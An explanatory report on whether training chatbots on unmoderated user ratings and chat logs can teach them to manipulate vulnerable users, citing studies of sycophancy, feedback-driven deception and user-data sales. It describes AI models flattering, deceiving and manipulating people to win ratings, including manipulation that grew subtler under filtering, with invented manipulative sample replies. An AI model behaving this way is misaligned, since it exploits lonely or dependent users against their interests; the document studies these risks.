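# Whether training AI on unmoderated user data can make it manipulate people, and how that would be detected

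## What is unmoderated user data, and what counts as manipulation?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies first train a model on a very large body of writing, then adjust it in further rounds of training. Some of the data for those later rounds can come from the chatbot's users, including what they type, how they rate the replies and how long they stay. A model that learns from its users' reactions might also learn to manipulate them, and people who are lonely, ill or dependent on the service would be most at risk of harm.

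Suppose a man who lives alone asks a chatbot whether he should stop seeing an old friend who has cancelled on him twice. The chatbot replies that he deserves better, that the friend plainly doesn't value him, and that he can always talk here instead. He feels understood and presses the thumbs-up button. Weeks later, the company uses the conversation and its positive rating to train the next version of the model, without anyone reading it first. Nobody at the company wanted to cut the man off from his friend. One such rating among millions would change almost nothing, but a few thousand might change how the model behaves.

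The man is invented, but his reaction is common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. After talking to that version, people were about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports the same loss of willingness to make amends after a single conversation. The experiments measured what people intended just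 after a chat, and the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings. The results therefore support the first half of the man's story (the thumbs-up for bad advice) but don't test the second half.

User data consist of the text of conversations, explicit ratings, and records of behaviour such as session length or return visits. The data are unmoderated when a company trains on them without a review that removes harmful exchanges or ratings that reward harmful replies. A vulnerable user is a person whom age, illness, distress, isolation or dependence makes easier to influence against their own interests. A confined user is a person who cannot easily leave the setting or choose another service, such as a prisoner, a ward patient or a care-home resident. The two conditions need not go together, since a prisoner may be in excellent mental health and a lonely person may be free to close the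 chat at any time. Confinement also makes the data harder to interpret, because a return visit is poor evidence of satisfaction when the user has nowhere else to go. People outside the vulnerable group can be influenced too. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy hardly changed when they accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI.

### The training stages, and where user data enter

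*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard training sequence of pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference alignment, to which some developers add more reinforcement learning. The man's conversation could be used at nearly any stage, and what the model can learn from it differs by stage.

In pre-training, the model practises predicting the next fragment of arbitrary text. Afterwards it can continue almost any document, but it has no settled habit of answering questions. If a company adds chat logs to this text, the model learns to predict both sides of the man's conversation, as it would any other document. Training at this stage doesn't use the thumbs-up.

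Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example replies to example requests. Developers can take only the requests from users' conversations and have staff or another model write new replies, or they can take both the requests and the original replies. The advice to drop the friend becomes an example for the model to copy only if they take both.

Preference tuning makes a model more likely to give replies that people preferred and less likely to give replies they rejected. It usually relies on paid annotators, who compare pairs of replies to the same request. Users make such comparisons only when a product shows them two answers and asks which is better. Mostly they give a single reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) therefore bases its experiments on Kahneman-Tversky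 Optimization, which works directly from these single ratings.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward signal, and training adjusts the model to raise that number. The reward signal often comes from a second model that developers have trained to predict human ratings, and it can also incorporate users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or return visits. Some reinforcement learning scores only checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so users' approval plays no role. Yang and colleagues count reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of preference alignment, so the border between these last two stages is partly a matter of definition.

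What matters more than the stage is which of two routes the data take. On the imitation route, the data contain a request $x$ and a reply $y$, and training raises

$$\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

the log of the probability that the model $\pi$ gives to that reply. On the reward route, the model produces the reply itself, and training raises the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

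Training a model to imitate replies makes it write more like whoever wrote them, whether or not those replies pleased anyone. If the model is instead trained with rewards, whatever scored well becomes more common. This can include a tactic that no person wrote down, if the model happens to produce it while generating replies.

A training run should be classed as training on reward if users' reactions selected or scored the replies, whatever its developers call the method. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model only on conversations that got a thumbs-up is using an imitation technique, but users' reactions decide what the model copies. Williams and colleagues tried a variant of this approach, Expert Iteration, in preliminary experiments and got results similar to those of their main method.

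### What moderation removes

A reviewer who opened the lonely man's conversation could delete the whole exchange, remove only the thumbs-up, or replace the bad reply with a better one. Deleting the exchange and its rating keeps the model from learning the reply either as an example or through reward. If the reviewer removes only the rating and the transcript stays in the fine-tuning set, the model still learns the reply as an example. A company can also make the opposite mistake, keeping the transcript out of the fine-tuning set when it has already passed the rating to the model that computes the reward.

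Whether data counts as moderated also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. An automatic filter for toxic language catches threats, slurs and instructions for self-harm, but the reply to the man contains none of these. It is warm and grammatical, and it is harmful because of what it advises this particular person to do. A dataset can therefore pass a conventional content filter and still be unmoderated in the sense used here. Removing names and phone numbers protects privacy, but a model can still learn the same behavior from the data. Even filtering for manipulation itself may not be enough. Williams and colleagues used a language model as a judge to remove problematic conversations from their training data, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

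### What counts as manipulation

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, experts often distinguish manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse the new belief. The line is hard to draw in practice. Carroll and colleagues (2023) found in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the possible notions of manipulation depend on four concepts, which are incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each is hard to apply to the example of the man and his friend.

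A system has an incentive to change a user if doing so would raise its score, which is plausibly the case when the training data includes thumbs-up ratings. But a model can have this incentive without acting on it, and it can also copy a manipulative reply that was never rewarded.

Intent is the natural test of whether a person is manipulating someone. There is no agreed method for determining a language model's intent, so Carroll and colleagues instead ask whether a system acts *as if* it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone.

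Covertness means that the man does not see how the reply influences him. Many cases of manipulation are covert, but some obvious ones are not. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. The target usually notices these, but people still call them manipulative.

Harm is the hardest to observe, because the loss of a friend may take months to show and because somebody has to decide what the man's interests are. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, split the concept in two. Process harm is the damage to a person's ability to reason and decide, and on their account manipulation always causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change in belief or behaviour is bad for the person.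 (Legal definitions draw the line in yet other places.)

Philosophers have not found a single feature that defines manipulation either. Some say that it bypasses reason, others that it tricks people into faulty beliefs or feelings, and others that it applies pressure short of coercion. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, as reported in the encyclopedia entry, combines two of these elements by requiring either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. A similar definition works for chatbots, in which manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness, and that serves an end other than their own.

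This definition doesn't require manipulation to be covert, so guilt trips count. It doesn't require intent either, because if it did, whether training can produce manipulation would depend on whether a model can intend anything. One drawback is that the definition excludes a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate to steer a patient towards the operation that is best for him, which some philosophers would call manipulation. Another is that "an end other than the person's own" is not always easy to identify. It is clearest when a model learns to manipulate through reward, where the end is the rating, the longer session or the sale. When a model has merely copied a tactic, the end is whatever the reply in fact promotes, which may be harder to establish.

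The neighbouring concepts are easiest to tell apart in replies to the same question. All of these are invented.

| Kind of influence | A reply to "Should I stop seeing her?" | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | "You said her father was ill that month. It may be worth asking her about it before you decide." | It offers a reason that he can check and reject. |
| Sycophancy | "You're completely right. Anyone in your place would be done with her." | It tells him what he hopes to hear. |
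| Deception | "Research shows that friends who cancel twice almost never change." (There is no such research.) | It plants a false belief. |
| Suggestion | "When did you first notice that she doesn't care about you?" | It slips an assumption into a question. |
| Manipulation | "People always leave you in the end. I won't, so talk to me instead." | It plays on his loneliness to keep him talking. |

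The rows overlap. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They treat coercion as separate because it restricts a person's options by force, and nudging as separate because it changes how the options are presented. Sycophancy is harder to classify. A chatbot that agrees with everyone about everything is sycophantic, but it may not be manipulative. If its agreement exploits a person's need for approval and serves to win a good rating, it also meets the definition of manipulation. Users may give a thumbs-up in either case, so the rating alone can't distinguish the two.

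### Suggestibility

Psychologists have a measure, developed for police interviews, of how readily a person gives way to suggestion. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* gives the usual definition of this suggestibility as the extent to which people come to accept messages during formal questioning "within a closed social interaction". The person must be uncertain, trust the questioner, and expect to be able to answer.

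Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026), in *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to...*, describe the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale. The participant hears a short story and recalls it. About 40 to 50 minutes later, the interviewer asks 20 questions about the story, 15 of them leading. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives an example of a leading question: "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?" The interviewer then tells the participant that there were mistakes, asks for more accuracy, and repeats all the questions. The Yield score is the number of leading questions the participant accepts the first time. The Shift score is the number of answers that change after the criticism. Total suggestibility is the sum of the two scores.

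The Yield and Shift scores seem to measure different weaknesses. In the first study of the scale, which Gudjonsson and colleagues cite, people with less confidence in their answers yielded more (a correlation of −0.29), while Shift was not significantly linked to confidence. This suggests that social pressure causes Shift and doubt about one's own memory causes Yield. Psychologists also separate suggestibility from compliance, which is going along with a request to avoid conflict or gain an immediate advantage, without private agreement. A rating button cannot separate the two, because a user who believes the chatbot and a user who just goes along with it may give the same rating.

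The model of suggestibility applies to people who ask a chatbot for personal advice, because they are usually uncertain and often trusting. But the scale tests a person's memory of a story while a human interviewer questions them, so a high score does not establish that a chatbot could talk that person out of a friendship.

### Three meanings of "trained to manipulate"

People who say that a company trained its chatbot to manipulate can mean different things, the simplest being that the developer intended it. Experiments have approximated this with instructions rather than training. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, gave GPT-4o hidden aims, such as making users emotionally dependent on it, and had 1,035 people talk to it or to versions without such aims. Harmful aims moved people's beliefs about 10 points on a 100-point scale in the intended direction,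 whereas prosocial aims produced no detectable shift. This is evidence that a model can manipulate people when researchers instruct it to, but not that ordinary training leads to manipulation.

A second meaning is that the training objective rewarded manipulation although nobody intended it. The lonely man's thumbs-up is an example, because the developer wanted satisfied users and replies that exploited loneliness produced them. Carroll and colleagues considered this possibility when they asked how far AI systems might manipulate people without their designers intending it.

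In the third case, the model learned the behaviour from its data. People often flatter, guilt-trip and pressure one another in writing, and a model that learns to predict such text may reproduce it in similar conversations, even without a reward for doing so. Yang and colleagues give some reason to take early training seriously. In the three families of open models they studied, sycophancy was already well established after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. This finding applies here only by analogy, because sycophancy is not manipulation and their models did not learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a deployed product.

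A case can move from one of these meanings to another over time. A developer may choose an objective innocently, then learn that it rewards manipulative replies and keep it because the product is doing well. From then on, the fact that nobody intended the behaviour at first no longer excuses letting it continue. Cheng and colleagues note that sycophancy drives engagement, which leaves developers little incentive to curb it. Yang and colleagues argue that if the behaviour comes from fine-tuning data, responsibility lies less with users' preferences than with the developers who chose the data.

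## Whose conversations are used for training?

The conversations used for training come mainly from people with consumer accounts who haven't changed the default settings. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all store users' conversations and train on them, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), although users can delete old chats or turn off some of the storage and training. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default. A lonely person's chats at home are therefore more likely to be used for training than an office worker's chats with the same model through an employer's account.

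Training terms differ between companies. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI let ChatGPT users opt out of training in the settings, but if they then rated a reply, the company could still train on that whole conversation. The lonely man's thumbs-up would therefore have let OpenAI train on his conversation even if he had opted out. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default until August 2025, when it began asking users to choose, with the switch preset to "on". It kept the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. Google warned Gemini users that human reviewers read some chats, and it kept those chats for up to three years even if the user deleted their history. Meta trained on conversations with its assistant and gave people in the EU a form to object. In December 2025 it also began using those conversations to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and in most countries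 people could refuse only by not using the assistant.

Character.AI is a companion app where people chat with invented characters. It tells users in the UK and the European Economic Area that they can opt out of having their chats used to train generative AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). This notice suggests that the company has trained on users' chats.

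Much less is publicly known about how companies filter this data. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. That protects privacy, but it would not remove, for example, advice to drop a friend. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders don't know what data the companies remove before training or how they clean the rest. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company's chat data are unmoderated in the sense used here.

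### Learning from purchases and likes

Users who never rate a reply still react to it, for instance by buying something or rephrasing their question. Two methods published in August and September 2026 turn such reactions into training signals without paid labelers.

The first is for shopping assistants. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a model on logs from Jingyan, the assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They began with about 7,000 sessions that had ended in a purchase. The model saw the conversation, the customer's profile and the products on offer, and had to write a reply with a ranked list of recommendations. Its reward depended on where it placed the item that the customer had in fact bought. With a single purchased item at position $k$, the ranking score they used works out as

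$$r = \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)} \quad \text{for } k \le 10,$$

and zero if the item is missing from the top ten. First place earns 1, second place about 0.63 and third place 0.5. A reply in the wrong format earns −1.

The second stage used customers' follow-up messages. A language model classified each one as a criticism, an unstated requirement, a flat rejection, a comparison between products or a change of subject. The researchers discarded the changes of subject. They showed each remaining message to a copy of the assistant in advance, then trained the original assistant, which hadn't seen the message, to shift its word-by-word probabilities towards the copy's. In effect, the assistant learned to answer as if it knew what the customer would complain about.

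After both stages, the model put the purchased item first in 42% of test sessions, up from 27%. The share of replies that resolved the customer's complaint, as judged by another language model, rose from just under 55% to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues treat a purchase as a reliable sign that the assistant met the customer's needs, but the reward is the same whether the buyer was pleased, under pressure or unable to afford the item. Silence is ambiguous too. In one of their examples, a customer asked for clothes that could arrive the same day, got a list of items arriving the next day, and left without replying or buying. The system rightly counted this as a complete rejection, but a customer who decided against an unwise purchase might leave in the same way.

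This model trained on stored logs, after the purchases had already happened, so it couldn't raise its reward by talking anyone into buying. It could only get better at predicting purchases, including any that the earlier assistant had pushed people into. But if a company repeats the process, the purchases that one version persuades customers to make become training targets for the next. Zhang and colleagues say that their method supports periodic updates from new feedback.

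The second method replaces the user with a simulation. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 435,000 samples, each with a history of 150 steps, from the logs of 2.5 million users of a short-video platform, which contained 636 million events. They trained a language model to predict from a person's history whether that person would like, share, favourite, dislike or comment on the next video. It was right about 70% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the same model without this training.

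They then froze the simulator and used it to train a much smaller recommender. For each user history, the recommender proposed eight items, and the simulator predicted a reaction to each one. The general reward is a weighted sum,

$$R = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{v}(\hat{s}),$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the predicted reaction, $\mathbf{v}$ turns it into numbers and $\mathbf{w}$ sets how much each kind of reaction counts. In the experiments the reward was simply a predicted rating from one to five stars, but a company could put the weight on comments or shares. Real users can't provide this kind of comparison, because once somebody has watched one video, they are no longer in the same state to be shown another.

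The simulator's predictions depend on a person's history. When the researchers changed someone's five-star ratings for a category to one star, it predicted much less interest in related items. On film reviews, its predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. The system recommends items and doesn't converse, and Li and colleagues did not test it on live users. They acknowledge that others could use simulated rewards to optimise for addictive behaviour. If the candidates were chatbot replies instead of videos, a model could in principle be trained on a simulation of one person before talking to them. This extension is an inference, and whether it worked would depend on how well the simulator predicted reactions to conversation.

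### How many users are in crisis or dependent?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups may overlap, so adding them up could overstate the total.

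These are counts of signs in text, not diagnoses. OpenAI worked with clinicians to describe worrying conversations, then searched for matches. It warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in the method can shift the figures considerably. A weekly count also misses people whose crisis fell in another week and people who never mention their distress.

OpenAI also reported shares of messages, which are lower. For example, 0.03% of messages showed signs of emotional attachment. This counts only the messages that show those signs, so if a person shows attachment in one message and asks for recipes in the next fifty, the fifty are left out. The figures therefore don't measure what share of all messages comes from vulnerable people, which is what matters for training.

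Vulnerability as defined here also covers much more than acute crisis. Age alone can make a person vulnerable, and about a tenth of Character.AI's US accounts belong to minors, according to figures state attorneys general gave in the company's bankruptcy. The proportion of vulnerable users therefore depends heavily on the product and on how one defines vulnerability.

### How a small group can supply many of the messages

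Suppose that a proportion $p$ of users is vulnerable and that each of them sends $k$ times as many messages as anyone else. Their share of all messages is

$$s = \frac{pk}{pk + (1-p)}.$$

If 2% of users are vulnerable and send ten times as many messages as others, then $s = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.98)$, or about 17%. The 2% and the factor of ten are assumptions for this example. The result is sensitive to both, and to what the company does with the data.

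| Assumption | Vulnerable users' share of messages |
|---|---|
| 2% of users, as many messages as others | 2% |
| 2% of users, ten times as many | 17% |
| The same, but half of the other users refuse training and no vulnerable users do | 29% |
| The same as the second row, but the company uses at most twice an ordinary user's messages from anyone | 4% |
| 0.15% of users, ten times as many | 1.5% |

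The third row is an extreme case, but some difference in this direction is plausible, since a person in distress is unlikely to look for a privacy setting. The fourth row shows that a company can undo most of the over-representation simply by limiting how much data it takes from each account, without knowing who is vulnerable.

Even the 17% may understate vulnerable users' influence on the conversations where it matters most. If they devoted half their messages to loneliness and relationships, and everyone else devoted one message in a hundred, vulnerable users would supply 91% of the messages on those subjects. A model's habits in such conversations would then come largely from them, although most of its training data would still be about other things. On the reward route, a group's influence depends on its share of ratings or other reactions, so a group that writes a lot but never rates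 anything would have little influence through thumbs-up data.

### The sale of Character.AI's chat histories

Chat histories can also outlast the company that collected them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license nearly all of its assets, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users at its peak but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by October.

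In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the terms of the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) gives the fullest account. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some chats were sexually explicit, and in others users had told "therapist" or "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address, and also to a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

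Of the items on that list, the risk scores may matter most for training. A careful buyer could use them to keep the conversations of people in danger out of a training set, but they would also help a careless or cynical buyer find the users who are easiest to keep talking. The attorneys general objected that the deal didn't limit what the buyer could do with the data, and that the buyer wouldn't have to honour deletion requests. They asked the court to require that any sale exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

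By then the court had ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent reviewer. Crowell & Moring report that the ombudsman must set out the privacy customers would likely lose or gain in a sale, and ways to reduce the losses. The US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcy cases, had objected that Character.AI's policy allowed it to disclose personal data in a sale of the business, while another notice stated that it didn't sell personal information for money. The states had wanted the ombudsman to have a broader remit, but on 17 November the judge chose the company's narrower version, as Sullivan (2026) reported in *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*.

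The states also complained that the first bidder, a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was anonymous. After a court filing named its backer, an affiliate of the investment firm Octave, the judge said on 24 November that he would approve Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder. Russ (2026), in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*, put its opening offer at $10 million. Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. CNA reported the winning bid as $24.7 million in cash, while the company's own figure of over $32 million includes other consideration. Disney agreed to pay a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology, which brings the cash total to $44.7 million.

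In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said chat histories would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, but the buyer would not receive accounts or data of users under 18. Excluding minors' data meets one of the states' main demands. However, the buyer would still receive adults' conversations with "therapist" characters and, if the exclusion relies on registered ages, the chats of any teenager who had signed up as an adult.

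The sale also includes the company's AI models. If Character.AI trained them on minors' chats, excluding those chats from the sale would not remove what the models had learned. For this reason, Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should establish how the company built its models before allowing anyone to buy them. Nothing in the announcement indicates that Smirks and Pangs plans to train on the histories, so the case shows who could obtain such data and how sensitive they are, but is not evidence of harmful training.

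The sales still needed the court's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the attorneys general and the ombudsman asked on 3 December for a week's delay.

### People who cannot leave

Unlike Character.AI's customers, who could close the app, prisoners in the United States often have no way to talk to their families except through a telephone company that records them. One such company, Securus Technologies, trained an AI model on years of these recordings, as James O'Donnell reported in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025. Securus trained one version on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. The model scans calls and messages for signs that someone is planning a crime and flags them for human investigators.

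Prisoners are notified that the company records their calls, but Bianca Tylek of the advocacy group Worth Rises told the magazine that their consent is coerced, since the alternative is losing touch with their families. The case shows that a company can build a training set from confined people's speech. But it is weak evidence about manipulation, because the model analyzes calls without writing replies that prisoners could rate, so it can't learn which replies win people over.

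If the operator of a chatbot on a prison tablet or in a care home trained it only on conversations with residents, $p$ in the formula above would be 1, and no larger group of ordinary users would dilute what it learned from them. The default exemption for business customers would offer limited protection. It keeps the original developer from training on the conversations, but an operator that stores them could still use them to train its own model.

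## Can a model learn manipulation by imitating conversations?

A model can learn manipulation by imitating conversations if they contain manipulative replies and it trains on those replies. An operator could fine-tune a model on a care home's chat logs without collecting any ratings, and the model would learn to answer residents as the previous chatbot did. If that chatbot had discouraged lonely residents from ringing their families, the new one would probably do the same. But imitation doesn't measure whether a tactic worked, so it doesn't push the model towards tactics that are absent from the conversations. The closest evidence is on sycophancy, which researchers have tracked through every stage of training in three families of open models.

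### Whose words the model copies

A chat log is one text with two authors, and the developer decides whose words the model should learn to write. Fine-tuning lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the $t$-th fragment of the conversation and $m_t$ is 1 for fragments that count and 0 for the rest. To build an assistant, developers usually set $m_t$ to 1 only for the chatbot's replies. The model still reads the user's messages, because they are among the earlier fragments, but it gets no practice in writing them.

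Suppose the lonely man types that nobody else has time for him, and the logged reply is "I'll always be here, so you don't need them." Training on this exchange makes that reply more likely after similar messages, but it should have much less effect on the model's answers to questions about spreadsheets. So if the earlier chatbot was indulgent only with people who sounded lonely, a model that copied it faithfully would be too. Imitation could therefore in principle pass on targeted manipulation, even if the training used no ratings.

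Developers can also do the reverse and train only on the user's words. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes two models trained on about 344,000 English conversations to write the user's next message. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of a million chats with ChatGPT. Researchers gathered the collection with users' consent between April 2023 and May 2024, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). Developers can use such models in place of real users to test a chatbot.

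A model trained on the lonely man's side of the conversation would learn how he responds to indulgence. It might learn to predict that he says thank you, comes back the next evening and stops mentioning his friend. Learning this weakness doesn't by itself make a model exploit it, just as a nurse may know which patients give in to flattery and never flatter them. The risk arises if a developer then uses the simulated man to score a chatbot's replies in a second training run, because his predicted reactions become a reward signal, much as the simulated viewers' reactions did for the video recommender.

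Such simulations may also be least reliable for the people who matter most here. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones, but it used only non-toxic English conversations from WildChat. A good result on that test is weak evidence that a simulator can predict what an angry person would write.

Two older chatbots copied offensive speech from users, but they are poor precedents for manipulation, which can be polite. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and sexist messages. Some of these only repeated what users had typed, because users could tell Tay to do so. The South Korean company Scatter Lab built Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, from private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps.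 The company suspended the service in January 2021 after Luda made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Nothing suggests that either chatbot used offensive speech to get something out of the people it was talking to.

### How a chatbot's own replies return

When a company fine-tunes a model on its own chat logs, the model learns to copy earlier versions of the company's chatbot. Suppose a share $q$ of the replies those versions gave were indulgent. If people write just as much after an indulgent reply as after an ordinary one, the share in the logs is also $q$, and a model that copies the logs perfectly will be indulgent as often as the earlier versions, but no more often.

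But people may not write equally much. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, and somebody who returns generates more text. If indulgence leads to $w$ times as many logged replies of the same kind, the share in the next version is

$$q' = \frac{wq}{wq + (1-q)}.$$

A small group of heavy users can supply a large share of all messages for the same reason. With the invented values $q = 5\%$ and $w = 1.5$, the share of indulgent replies rises to about 7% after one round and 29% after five. If half of the examples in every round come instead from an independent source in which 5% of replies are indulgent, the share settles at about 9%. The calculation assumes perfect copying, which no real training run achieves, but it shows why a company that trains on logs should keep mixing in replies from elsewhere.

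Training on conversation logs can blur the distinction between imitation and reward. Even if nobody rates replies or selects the popular ones, users' behaviour still determines how often the model sees each kind of reply, because long conversations fill more of a log than short ones. Sampling the same number of replies from every user would remove part of this effect.

A chatbot's old replies might also carry traits that no reader could find in them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on these numbers, sometimes developed a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a smaller open model. How general the effect is remains in dispute.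 The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. A preference for cats is also very different from a habit of isolating people, but the experiment gives a reason not to assume that replies are harmless because they read harmlessly.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Researchers have usually blamed preference tuning for sycophancy, reasoning that people prefer replies that agree with them. Yang and colleagues tested this on three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, by measuring sycophancy in copies saved at each stage of training. The models' developers have released these copies along with most of the training data.

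They ran three tests. In SycEval, the model answers questions in mathematics and medicine, then receives rebuttals supporting a wrong answer, some with an invented citation. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. In the Perez test, a person describes their background and beliefs, then asks for the model's opinion. The score is how often the model sides with that person, so 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT consists of requests for advice, posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and statements that rest on an unproven assumption. Another model judges whether each reply validates the person's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing.

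The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
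| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned checkpoint's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's. Preference tuning raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 percentage points in four comparisons, three of which were in OLMo 3. The largest late increase came in OLMo 3's last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which used no human approval and raised the model's Perez score by almost 12 points.

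Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic in some respects but not others. All three gave in to wrong rebuttals less often than before, but they avoided direct guidance and validated people's feelings far more often. On open-ended requests for advice, the pre-trained models validated the user in 22% to 30% of replies, or 37% to 47% counting only coherent replies that addressed the user's situation. The fine-tuned models did so in 65% to 84% of replies, and people who had answered the same requests did so in 19%.

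This part of the study is the most relevant to the lonely man, and here preference tuning can contribute to the problem. When OLMo 3 replied to Reddit posters who were in the wrong, preference tuning raised its rate of validation from 74% to 88%. It also made the model less willing to accept the poster's framing, so the two changes partly cancel out in an overall measure of sycophancy. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, preference tuning reduced validation of the same posters.

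The study supports the claim that sycophancy was largely in place before these developers began preference tuning, but not the stronger claim that it comes from imitation rather than human approval. Other models, which had themselves gone through preference tuning, wrote a sizeable portion of the fine-tuning replies. Human approval could therefore have shaped the replies that the new models learned to imitate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

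The fixed order of the stages also limited the effect of preference tuning, because SmolLM3 already sided with the user 92% of the time after fine-tuning. Preference tuning might have raised that rate more in a model fine-tuned on blunter replies.

The study also measured sycophancy, not manipulation, and its preference data came from public datasets. People who depend on a chatbot may give a thumbs-up to quite different replies, so the small effect of preference tuning in the study is not good evidence that training on live ratings would be safe.

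### Reading a trait from the model's activations

To find out which data encouraged sycophancy, Yang and colleagues scored thousands of training examples using a method related to persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Persona Vectors*. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to a character trait.

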